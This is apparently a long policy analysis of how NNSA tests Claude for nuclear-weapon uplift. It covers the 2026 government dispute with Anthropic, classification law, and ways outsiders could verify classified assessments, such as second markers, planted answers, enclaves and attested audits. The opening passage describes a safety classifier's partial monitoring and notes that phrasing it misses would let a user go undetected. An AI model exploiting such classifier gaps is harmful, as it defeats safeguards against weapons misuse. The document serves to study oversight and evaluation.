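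The classifier also monitors only a percentage of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic hasn't given the figure. If it were a tenth, the classifier would catch about 9 or 10 of the 100 harmful conversations. The chance of detection rises with repeated use, though, and someone building a weapon would need help many times. A person who had 20 harmful conversations, each with a one-in-ten chance of being monitored, would have about an 86% chance of triggering at least one alarm. This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, but a user who has found phrasing that the classifier misses could have all 20 without triggering any.

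All of these figures describe a filter that classifies conversations by topic. They don't measure uplift, because the filter would work equally well if Claude's answers were wrong. NNSA's specialists confirmed that a prompt was worrying, but this doesn't show whether Claude's answer to it was correct. The only public numbers therefore concern the part of the work that depends least on secret records.

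### Heidy Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf argued in Matthew Gault's October 2025 WIRED article that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She has a background in nuclear safety and works at the AI Now Institute, which says she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater".

A model might give uplift without secret training data, but her argument points to a real difficulty in interpreting NNSA's tests. If the specialists failed to get anything dangerous out of Claude, the model may have lacked the ability, or the specialists may have asked the wrong questions. An outsider would need to see the questions to tell which, and the questions are secret. The comparison with a magic trick is fair to that extent, because the audience sees the result but not how it was produced.

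Anthropic and NNSA had both defended the work before she criticized it. Anthropic argued that developers need to keep monitoring models as they become more capable. That partly answers her, because it justifies a filter as preparation for later models even if the current one is harmless. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 that there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce output that posed nuclear or radiological risks. This is a reason to run the tests, but it doesn't address whether a model without secret training data could fail them.

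A developer can reasonably install a filter before knowing whether its model is dangerous, because the filter's drawbacks are small compared with the harm it might prevent. It can also flag users whose behavior deserves attention even if every answer they get is wrong, such as someone who asks fifty questions about how to build a weapon.

Anthropic's name for this work, "nuclear safeguards", may add to the impression of theatre, because the term already has a meaning in the nuclear field. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines the objective of safeguards as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. International inspectors visit sites and check a country's records against the material they find. Anthropic's classifier is also meant to detect misuse early, but Anthropic both runs it and reports how well it works.

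### The order to stop using Anthropic's technology

In late February 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem 2026) describes the dispute behind the order. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its rules against using it for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance. The dispute reportedly came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. NNSA's tests were not part of the dispute.

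The order to stop using Anthropic's technology probably affected NNSA's tests of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Testing Claude for danger is arguably a use of the technology, because NNSA has to run the model on its own systems. But an order to stop relying on a product arguably shouldn't stop officials from checking whether it is safe. It is not publicly known whether NNSA stopped testing, continued during the phase-out or has since resumed.

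The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* notes that this label is usually for companies from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei, and that in theory it stops Anthropic from working with any company that has military contracts. This could make testing Claude for nuclear risks harder even if the Department of Energy wanted to continue, because Amazon, which helped prepare Claude for government use, sells services to the Pentagon, and private contractors run the weapons laboratories.

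Anthropic challenged the supply-chain risk designation in two courts because the government had applied it under two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the company's products were no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, the company lost in the appeals court in Washington, D.C. (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

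Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Washington judges split two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic could influence its software, since it trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks. This reasoning is awkward for nuclear testing, because NNSA would want a model to refuse many of the prompts in a red-teaming exercise.

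The two rulings leave NNSA's position uncertain. The California case concerned a wider government ban, while the Pentagon's label under procurement rules stayed in force, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on Al Jazeera and Reuters. If so, the Department of Energy may be free to work with Anthropic again even though the Pentagon and its contractors are not. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. The label therefore remained in force as December approached.

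The government has been willing to make exceptions. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relays a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff approved an arrangement for the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency unconnected with NNSA. Officials made the exception because the intelligence agencies lacked the newest chips and Anthropic's Mythos model could run on older ones. They could presumably make another to find out whether the company's models would help someone build a bomb.

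### Nuclear risk drops out of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's publications changed during the same months. The Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, still included the paragraph on the NNSA partnership. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has no section on nuclear or radiological risk. Its chapter on chemical and biological evaluations replaces the older card's chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations.

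Anthropic had evidently made nuclear risk a lower priority before NNSA began its review, and the timing suggests that the president's order was not the reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, was the first under a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. That version took effect on 24 February, a few days before the order. None of its four priority categories covers nuclear risk. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI models, and one concerns AI that automates research. The dispute with the Pentagon had already begun, however, so the new policy and the order may be partly related.

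Anthropic may still be working on nuclear safety despite the change. It says it focuses these reports on a small number of threats and deals with wider legal requirements in separate documents, and the classifier may well still be running. But OpenAI had already removed nuclear risk from its tracked list in 2025, so neither company now seems to have a published nuclear threshold that would trigger extra safeguards.

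Other US government testing of Claude may also have shrunk. The Opus 4.6 card has sections on biological and cyber testing by CAISI. The table of contents for the Opus 5 card doesn't mention CAISI, though it lists Britain's AI Security Institute twice. CAISI's testing could still be covered in a section on "additional external testing".

### When the only qualified assessor is unavailable

If NNSA did stop testing in 2026, Anthropic could keep running the classifier, because it has the software and the list of risk indicators. But the list would gradually go out of date, and Anthropic would have nobody to confirm new labels. The assessment of weapon design would stop altogether. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, and no one who could check their design answers against classified records would have tested them.

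It would be hard to find a substitute inside the United States. All three weapons laboratories work for NNSA, and CAISI would have to turn to the Department of Energy, which NNSA is part of. The Pentagon has some of the relevant knowledge, but it is the other party to the dispute. Anthropic could hire retired weapons designers, but they would still be bound by secrecy and would need the government's permission to consult the records.

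A developer in this position could hold back each new model until the assessor returned. That is the most cautious policy, and it would be reasonable if the absence were brief. But it would let a government block a company's products by declining to test them, and here the government was already in a public fight with the company over something else. A developer that expects to be punished this way also has less reason to agree to testing.

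The developer could instead act as though the model had failed the test. This would hinder relatively little work in weapon design, because few people outside government have a legitimate need for detailed help. It would hinder much more in biology, where many researchers ask questions that resemble dangerous ones. But safeguards can fail, and a developer that doesn't know how good its model's design answers are can't tell how much harm a failure would do. The policy also wouldn't work for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Their developers can't take a release back, so they most need a real assessment beforehand.

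Anthropic could run unclassified tests without NNSA, but as of February 2026 it ran no nuclear or radiological tests itself. If NNSA had withdrawn then, Anthropic would have been left without even the early warning that uncleared staff can provide. Proposed outside assessors could reduce this dependence on one agency, but they couldn't replace NNSA's records.

A more basic problem is that the arrangement was voluntary. NNSA had no known legal duty to test Claude, and Anthropic had no duty to submit it. The 2024 presidential memorandum gave the Department of Energy an instruction, but a later president can withdraw it. Congress could require NNSA to test any model above a certain level of ability, regardless of the government's other disputes with the developer. Without such a requirement, a disagreement about autonomous weapons and surveillance can determine whether anyone checks a model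 for nuclear risk.

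## How outsiders could check a classified assessment

NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics, and Anthropic publishes none of the results, so outsiders have almost nothing to check. Some of this secrecy is voluntary, and the rest results from rules on what people with access to weapons secrets may say in public.

### The no-comment rule

The main rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). People with access to Restricted Data who see such information in the open literature must not "confirm or expand upon" its classification status or technical accuracy. The stated reason is that a comment can do more damage than the publication did, by showing readers where the secret is or that it is correct. An earlier version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013), covered only classified information, while the current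 rule also covers information that the person only suspects is classified.

Suppose a magazine prints ten claims about weapon design, six of which are true and secret. If a cleared physicist corrected the four false ones, readers would take her silence about the other six as confirmation. To protect those six, she has to say nothing about any of the ten.

Publishing the marks given to a model's answers creates the same problem. If anyone can get the same answer from a public chatbot, marking it "correct" confirms a claim that anyone can read, even if the answer isn't in the open literature. Marking it "wrong" reveals less, but still helps a weapon builder rule something out.

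### What an assessor could publish

Under the same regulations, officials can classify two unclassified facts that reveal a secret when combined. They can also classify a large collection of unclassified facts because of its "selection, arrangement, or completeness". This could apply to a good test, because its questions are deliberately selected. If a specialist picks 200 questions from published physics papers because those are the problems that stop bomb-builders, the list may be more sensitive than any of the papers.

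| What NNSA might publish | What an outsider could learn | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | How accurate the model is on average | Official review |
| A score for each topic | Where the model is strong, and which topics the testers chose | The list of topics may be classified as a collection |
| The questions | Which problems matter to a builder | The same, and more serious |
| Answers without marks | What the model claims | The answers may contain Restricted Data |
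| Marked answers | Which claims are true | The no-comment rule, as well as any Restricted Data in the answers |

Published scores can reveal which of a model's answers are correct. If outsiders can reproduce the model's 100 answers, a score of 100 confirms all of them, whereas a score of 70 leaves them unsure about each one. If two versions of a model differ in a single answer and the score rises from 70 to 71, outsiders can tell that the new answer is right. An assessor can reduce this risk by keeping the answers secret, rounding the scores and publishing only one score per model.

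Other parts of the regulations favour openness. Where it is important to give the public as much as possible, writers should put classified material in a separate addendum. Officials may not classify information to hide an error or prevent embarrassment, so they could not properly withhold a figure just because it showed that NNSA's markers often disagreed. But an outsider who can't see the figure can't tell why it is missing. Another agency couldn't overrule the decision either, because the Atomic Energy Act gives the Department of Energy authority over Restricted Data across the whole government, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

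### When an academic gets an accurate answer

If a physicist without a clearance tests an open-weight model and it produces an accurate weapon design, that design is Restricted Data under the born-secret reading. According to Zhang and Henderson, it is a crime to communicate or receive Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. They add that the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" break the Atomic Energy Act, and that the Secretary of Energy can subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs.

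Zhang and Henderson suggest that the model itself might be born secret if users can retrieve the information from its weights. Everyone who had downloaded the open-weight model might then already hold Restricted Data without knowing it. If the model is closed and its developer can filter what it produces, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

A researcher who wants to prevent harm has no intent to injure anyone, but "reason to believe" is a lower standard. In Zhang and Henderson's reading of the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren treated this element as met once the government had shown that the material could do harm. They argue that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could therefore count against the developer. The same reasoning would apply to an academic whose paper warns that a model gives dangerous weapons advice.

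Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that courts would find a model liable for communicating Restricted Data, even if it had pieced the information together from public sources. That seems too confident, because Warren's ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts, and prosecutors have been reluctant to bring such cases. The government is more likely to ask the physicist to stop, which would still end her study. It made the same request of the centrifuge companies in the 1960s.

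Under the regulations, new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the Director of the department's Office of Classification decides. But information generated privately, like the physicist's, also needs a written decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, which the department must then announce. Until one of them signs, it is unclear whether she has Restricted Data. She is supposed to submit a paper that might contain it for review before publishing, but the reviewers would tell her only whether the paper is classified, not whether the design is right.

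The constitutional question is not the only one still open. No court is known to have decided:

- whether text that a model generates can be Restricted Data
- whether a model's weights can be, and whether downloading them counts as receiving it
- who communicates the information: the developer, the company that runs the model, or the user who asked
- whether good-faith safety testing can meet the "reason to believe" standard.

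Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a testing process that smaller developers can use. Until it does, checking how NNSA marks answers is much safer for an academic than collecting accurate answers independently.

### Marking the answers twice

A second cleared team, preferably from another weapons laboratory, could mark a random sample of the answers without seeing the first team's marks. NNSA could then publish how often the two teams agreed without revealing anything about weapons.

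The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because two teams that mark almost everything wrong will agree often even if they are careless. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose the teams agree on 85% of answers. Kappa is fairly high, at 0.70, if each team marks half the answers correct, because chance would give 50% agreement. It falls to 0.17 if each marks only 10% correct, because chance would give 82%. NNSA should therefore publish kappa, or the figures needed to calculate it.

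The second team could check the reference answers too. In *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), several experts write questions and answers, then try each other's questions without seeing the answers, leaving blank any they aren't confident about. An auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which they disagreed. This catches a reference answer that is one specialist's mistake. It may also remove the hardest questions, so the auditor should report how many they dropped.

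Government agencies that handle Restricted Data must already review a sample of their classification decisions periodically, partly to see whether they were accurate. Reviewing a sample of the marks given to AI answers in the same way would be a modest extension.

High agreement shows that the marks don't depend on who gave them. Both teams could still make the same mistake, because they would consult much the same records and might have trained under the same people.

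### Planting answers of known quality

To measure the markers' errors directly, a third cleared person could slip in some answers whose quality is already known. Some would be correct according to the records, and others would contain a deliberate error. The markers wouldn't know which answers were planted. Let $s$ be the share of correct planted answers that they accept, $t$ the share of wrong ones that they reject, and $p$ the share of the model's own answers that they mark correct. The model's true accuracy $A$ is then

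$$A = \frac{p + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

In a hypothetical example, the markers accept 36 of 40 correct planted answers and reject 32 of 40 wrong ones, so $s$ is 0.9 and $t$ is 0.8. They mark 40% of the model's answers correct. The formula gives a true accuracy of about 29%, which is lower because the markers accept many wrong answers.

Forty planted answers of each kind are too few for a precise correction. The 95% range for $t$ runs from about 68% to 92%, and that uncertainty alone would put the model's accuracy anywhere between 14% and 39%. With 400 of each kind, the accuracy range would narrow to 24% to 32%. Writing 800 convincing answers about weapon design would take cleared specialists a long time, though they could reuse the answers for later models.

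The planted answers must also resemble the model's own work. A marker who catches 40 crude errors may still miss a strong model's subtle mistakes. A better planted answer would be a real one with one step changed. Even then, the person who plants it must rely on the same classified records to know whether it is right.

### Publishing the method without the questions

Before a test, NNSA could publish the number of questions, how it chose them, who will mark the answers, how long testers will spend trying to get the model's best performance, and whether the model's safeguards will be on. It could also state in advance what score would lead it to warn the developer. After the test, it could publish the results in the form it had promised and put everything else in a classified addendum.

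Outsiders could find many faults in a classified assessment without a clearance. A statistician, for example, could see that a test has too few questions, or that the testers used a version of the model that refuses to answer. Announcing the threshold before testing would also stop anyone from adjusting it to suit the result.

NNSA could publish scores by topic without revealing a new list of topics by using one that is already public. The regulations name six areas presumed to be Restricted Data, including detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the critical steps in producing nuclear material. Scores for each area would still need review, but they would show whether the model was failing on background science or on the subjects that officials protect most.

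A published method can't show whether the testers followed it or whether the secret questions were good. Someone outside NNSA has to see the questions to check.

### Cleared panels and the Federation of American Scientists' proposal

A panel could check a classified assessment if its members had clearances and the government accepted that they needed to know the contents. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, might convene one, or a research centre might supply the members. They would read the questions, the reference answers and a sample of marked answers, write a secret report, and publish a short verdict after official review. The panel should agree on the possible verdicts beforehand, such as "adequate", "inadequate" and "unable to judge", so that officials can't negotiate the wording once they know the result.

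The panel would not be fully independent. The Department of Energy would control access to the records and review the public summary, and many people qualified to judge weapon design answers have spent their careers in the department's laboratories. The panel could partly address this by publishing how its members voted and where they had worked.

Mingyan Liu makes a similar proposal for cyber testing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency helps set a classified standard for models' cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. Liu objects that no outsider with the right expertise can catch errors. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit institutions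 that work mainly for a government sponsor. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University.

These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they have done cyber work for the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

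Liu's objection applies more strongly to nuclear risk assessments of AI models, because NNSA supplies the expertise, marks the answers and decides what to tell the developer. But her remedy is harder to apply there. She chose centres that already know about cyber security, where an assessor can often settle a doubt by experiment. In nuclear weapon design, the centres that know the most are NNSA's own three laboratories, which are also federally funded. They are independent of Anthropic but not of NNSA, whose work they would be checking.

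A workable version would split the job between one of Liu's centres and a laboratory that hadn't taken part in the original test. The centre could draw the random samples, plant answers, hide the first team's marks and calculate the error rates, while the laboratory could supply the second markers. The centre's staff would need clearances but wouldn't have to be weapons designers. They couldn't confirm that the physics was right, but they could report whether the markers were consistent and whether NNSA had followed its own method.

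### Hashed answer keys

Some researchers want to replace part of this trust in people with cryptography. Bricman's proposal, the hashmark, uses hashing, which turns text into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back into the original. Websites store passwords this way. The experts hash their agreed answers, and the auditor publishes the questions with the hashes. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether it matches.

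The match has to be exact, because changing one character produces a completely different hash. Each question therefore needs a short answer with only one accepted form, such as the standard name of a chemical. That rules out questions that call for an explanation, and most design problems.

The answer must also be hard to guess, since an attacker can hash one guess after another. Bricman suggests making the calculation so slow that one processor core can try only about one guess a minute. This works well only when the number of possible answers is huge. If the answer is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, one core can try them all in under 17 hours, and 100 cores can do it in ten minutes. Bricman acknowledges that a language model can speed this up by suggesting the most likely answers first.

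The method has a worse problem for weapon design, because hashmarks are meant to let outsiders verify what they already know, and a weapons programme wants that verification. A public hashmark would confirm any correct guess, much as the government's affidavits confirmed Morland's account, so the no-comment rule should exclude it.

Hashing could still serve a smaller purpose. NNSA could combine its answer key with a long random string and publish a single hash of the result before the test. The random string would make it infeasible to recover the answers by hashing guesses. A cleared reviewer could later hash the sealed key and string to confirm that nobody had changed the key after seeing the model's answers. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes related commitments for tracking warheads under a treaty, so that one country can hold another to its declarations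 without seeing sensitive data. The hash would not show whether the answers in NNSA's key were correct.

### Secure enclaves

Developers don't want to hand over their models, and evaluators don't want developers to see their questions. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), existing arrangements protect the evaluators' secrets especially poorly. A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides. It is a sealed-off environment inside a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it.

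Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure along these lines:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts an enclave.
2. Each asks the chip for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks that this is the software they expected.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions. Either can black out parts of their code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out.
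4. Both approve the test. The enclave runs it and releases the result to whoever they have agreed should get it.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, a 2024 pilot that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. It took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. The computers needed only 71 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest agreeing what to run.

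In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that involved real secrets. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, put unpublished questions to the model, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate set. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the model's weights and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or responses.

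AVERI's questions covered many hazards, including nuclear ones. Its staff decrypted the responses and judged them against published categories of harmful content, which doesn't require weapon design records. The test therefore didn't solve the problem of judging whether responses are accurate. If the questions were about real weapon design, cleared experts would have to read the responses on a system approved for Restricted Data, and an ordinary commercial cloud wouldn't qualify just because its chips encrypt their memory.

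The test also required a good deal of trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's signature. Some of Google's code was too difficult to adapt in time, so AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect all of the code. Trask, Messing and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge these gaps.

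An enclave could still improve on the present arrangement with NNSA. A developer could submit its newest model without giving the government a copy, and NNSA could be more confident that its questions wouldn't end up in the training data. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on this kind of testing, but the example it gives is about measuring how much AI improves productivity and doesn't involve weapons.

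### Attested audits

An outsider may also want proof that the model NNSA tested is the one the public is using. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this. The auditor loads encrypted questions and marking code into an enclave, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, questions and code. It then publishes the statement in a public log. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, they can get a signed confirmation that it is the same model and received that score.

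The log would answer several open questions about Claude, such as which versions NNSA tested and when. It would also show if a developer had quietly released a different version from the one tested, and nobody could publish a result for a test that never happened.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this approach on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Their enclave used ordinary processors and produced fewer than 2 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on a standard graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the graphics chip. Newer graphics chips with built-in enclaves should be far cheaper, and speed would not matter much for a nuclear risk assessment with a few hundred questions.

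Marking is again the difficulty. The enclave could sign the results of those benchmarks because software scored the answers. If cleared experts have to read each answer, its signature would cover the questions and answers but not the experts' judgement. The experts could sign their marks separately, which would show who gave each mark but not whether it was right.

Users must also trust the company that makes the secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which maker's signature to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the questions. That risk may be acceptable for an ordinary benchmark, but it is not worth taking for Restricted Data.

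### Warhead inspections and the problem of the reference

Arms control researchers have worked for years on the similar problem of how an inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain their 2012 proposal with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If they all match, he can be fairly sure that the tenth does too, because Alice would have had only a one-in-ten chance of getting away with rigging one pair. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts again. If the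 totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

The warhead version uses neutron images instead of marbles. The owner preloads a set of detectors with the "negative" of the image that a reference warhead would produce. If the inspected weapon is identical, its image fills in the negative exactly and every detector shows the same count, as if nothing had been there. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on which object, so the owner can't reliably pair a doctored set with a fake. In slides from a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

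Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with blocks of aluminium and steel. They inspected one object that matched the reference and four they had altered, much as an assessor might plant wrong answers. The method could confirm a match without revealing the pattern of the blocks and identify objects that differed significantly.

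These measurements compare one object with another. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that they all depend on the reference warhead being authentic. If the owner supplies a fake reference and identical fakes for inspection, the fakes will all pass.

Hashed answer keys, enclaves and attested audits cannot show that the reference answers are correct. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that secure hardware could show that a test ran on the model in question while revealing only the result. Hashes can show that nobody changed the answer key. But if a reference answer is wrong, the enclave will produce a wrong score with a valid signature.

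Arms control offers a partial solution, in which inspectors could arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen missile base and take their reference warhead from a missile on active duty. A country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes. A cleared panel could similarly pick design and test records at random from the archives, using only those that predate AI testing, and have specialists write questions from them. The laboratories relied on those records to build real weapons, and nobody could have written them to make a language model look safe or dangerous because they predate such testing.

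The comparison is imperfect because most of those records presumably concern sophisticated American weapons and may be a poor guide to whether a crude device would work. Another difference is that an inspector can watch a warhead being taken from a missile, while an uncleared outsider couldn't watch the panel members choose their records and would have to trust their account.

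## What assessors in other countries can do

People around the world use American AI models, so other governments have good reason to check whether those models would help someone build a weapon or attack a reactor. How much they can check depends mainly on what they may lawfully know about weapon design.

| Assessor | Knowledge of weapon design | Assessment open to it |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Its own records, and American information under a 1958 agreement | Marking design answers on secure government systems; all unclassified tests |
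| France, China and other nuclear-armed states | Their own records | The same, but without comparing their marks with American ones |
| States without nuclear weapons | Open literature, and in a few cases secret knowledge of enrichment | Theft, sabotage and radiological tests; rejecting designs with obvious errors |
| The EU's AI Office | Open literature | Reviewing developers' reports; unclassified tests |

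### The United Kingdom and the 1958 agreement

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs and maintains Britain's warheads. Its scientists could mark a model's answers against British records, and they also have some American information, because the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in 1958. Under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959), classified information, including Restricted Data, may pass for two kinds of purpose:

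- military needs that both governments agree on, such as defence planning, training, and evaluating what potential enemies could do with atomic weapons
- improving the recipient's "atomic weapon design, development and fabrication capability", if the government sending the information judges it necessary.

Testing a commercial chatbot doesn't clearly fit either purpose. Officials could argue that a terrorist group with a chatbot is a potential enemy whose abilities they need to evaluate. But the recipient may use the information only for defence plans in the governments' mutual interest, unless the governments agree on a civil use. Helping a company decide whether to release a product would stretch that wording. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, President George W. Bush justified continuing the cooperation on purely military grounds, saying it would help Britain maintain "a credible nuclear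 force".

AWE could in principle avoid the problem by using only British records, but after more than sixty years of exchange, its scientists may find it hard to say which parts of their knowledge are purely British. The safest course would be for the two governments to agree explicitly that AI testing is a permitted use.

The agreement also lets the sending government specify which categories of people may see the information, so the United States could exclude staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) even if they hold British clearances. Britain needs American consent to pass American information to France or the European Union, unless the United States has already given them the same information. Neither side guarantees that what it sends is accurate or complete, so AWE would still have to judge whether an American record was reliable enough to use as a reference answer.

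British access looks more durable than Anthropic's arrangement with NNSA. The Acronym Institute reproduces a 2004 explanation that the part of Britain's agreement with the United States needing renewal every ten years covers materials and equipment. Under a separate rule in the original text, either government can end the exchange of information on its own, but only at the end of a five-year term and with a year's notice. The United States can still decline to send a particular document at any time.

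### Whether Britain tests models for nuclear risk

AISI's public documents don't list nuclear weapons among the risks it tests for. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* names six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which covers two years of testing, mentions biology and chemistry but not nuclear physics.

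AISI withholds the details of "dual-use science", so the term could conceivably include nuclear work. But its summary of its priorities refers to "chemical-biological risks", which suggests a narrower meaning. AISI's named government partners include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory but not AWE, although AISI also works with an unspecified "national security community".

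AISI could probably contribute to a secret test. It has about 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its staff know how to get a model's best performance, while AWE has the expertise to mark the model's answers about weapon design. There is no well-known public account of the two doing this together, or of AWE testing models alone, but British officials would have little reason to announce such tests.

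A British test would also be a useful check on NNSA. AWE doesn't work for NNSA, so it would be a more independent second assessor than another American weapons laboratory. But decades of exchange may have given both countries some of the same mistaken beliefs.

### France, China and other nuclear-armed states

France and China have designed and tested nuclear weapons, so their specialists can check a model's answers against their records. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have weapons programmes, though their experience varies greatly.

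None of these countries can freely compare its marks with American ones. If French and American specialists marked the same 100 answers and disagreed about six, each side would learn where the other's knowledge differs from its own, and might learn which design choices the other has found to work. Exchanging only a rounded score would reveal much less of this knowledge, but would also be much less useful for judging whose marks were right.

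France is an American ally, so some exchange of classified information is possible. *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1956) records a 1955 agreement to make atomic information available to NATO. The agreement's stated aim was to prepare the allies for "the contingencies of atomic warfare", which is a different need from assessing bomb designs. Cooperation with China would be far harder, and the American and Chinese governments would each have reason to suspect the other of exaggerating the dangers of a rival's models.

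The public signs of interest in France and China fall well short of showing that weapons scientists in either country have tested an AI model for nuclear risks. AISI announced a collaboration with Inria, a French computer science institute, in February 2024. The same year, a Chinese standards committee warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and acquire nuclear weapons. Either country could test models in secret, so silence from their governments is weak evidence that they haven't.

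Assessors in other countries, like NNSA, couldn't safely test a closed American model by typing weapon design questions into a public chatbot. They would need either a copy of the model on their own systems, which the company might refuse to provide, or a secure enclave that both they and the company trusted.

### States without nuclear weapons and the treaty limit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an obstacle to Germany or Japan acquiring what NNSA has, specialists with access to weapons records. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I commits these five "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them, and Article II commits the other members not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them.

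Sharing reference answers for a safety test could count as assistance under the treaty, even if nobody intends to build a weapon. The treaty doesn't mention AI tests or ban every exchange of nuclear information, but a good set of reference answers would explain the problems that stop people from building a weapon and how to solve them. The recipient could use the answers to build one later, whatever its government intended when it asked. Sharing them, even to make AI safer, would therefore increase the risk that the tests are meant to detect.

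The treaty allows less sensitive help. A nuclear-weapon state could warn that a model seems dangerous, share advice on safeguards, or mark the model's answers itself and report an overall result. The United States might also be willing to share a version of NNSA's risk indicators with allied governments.

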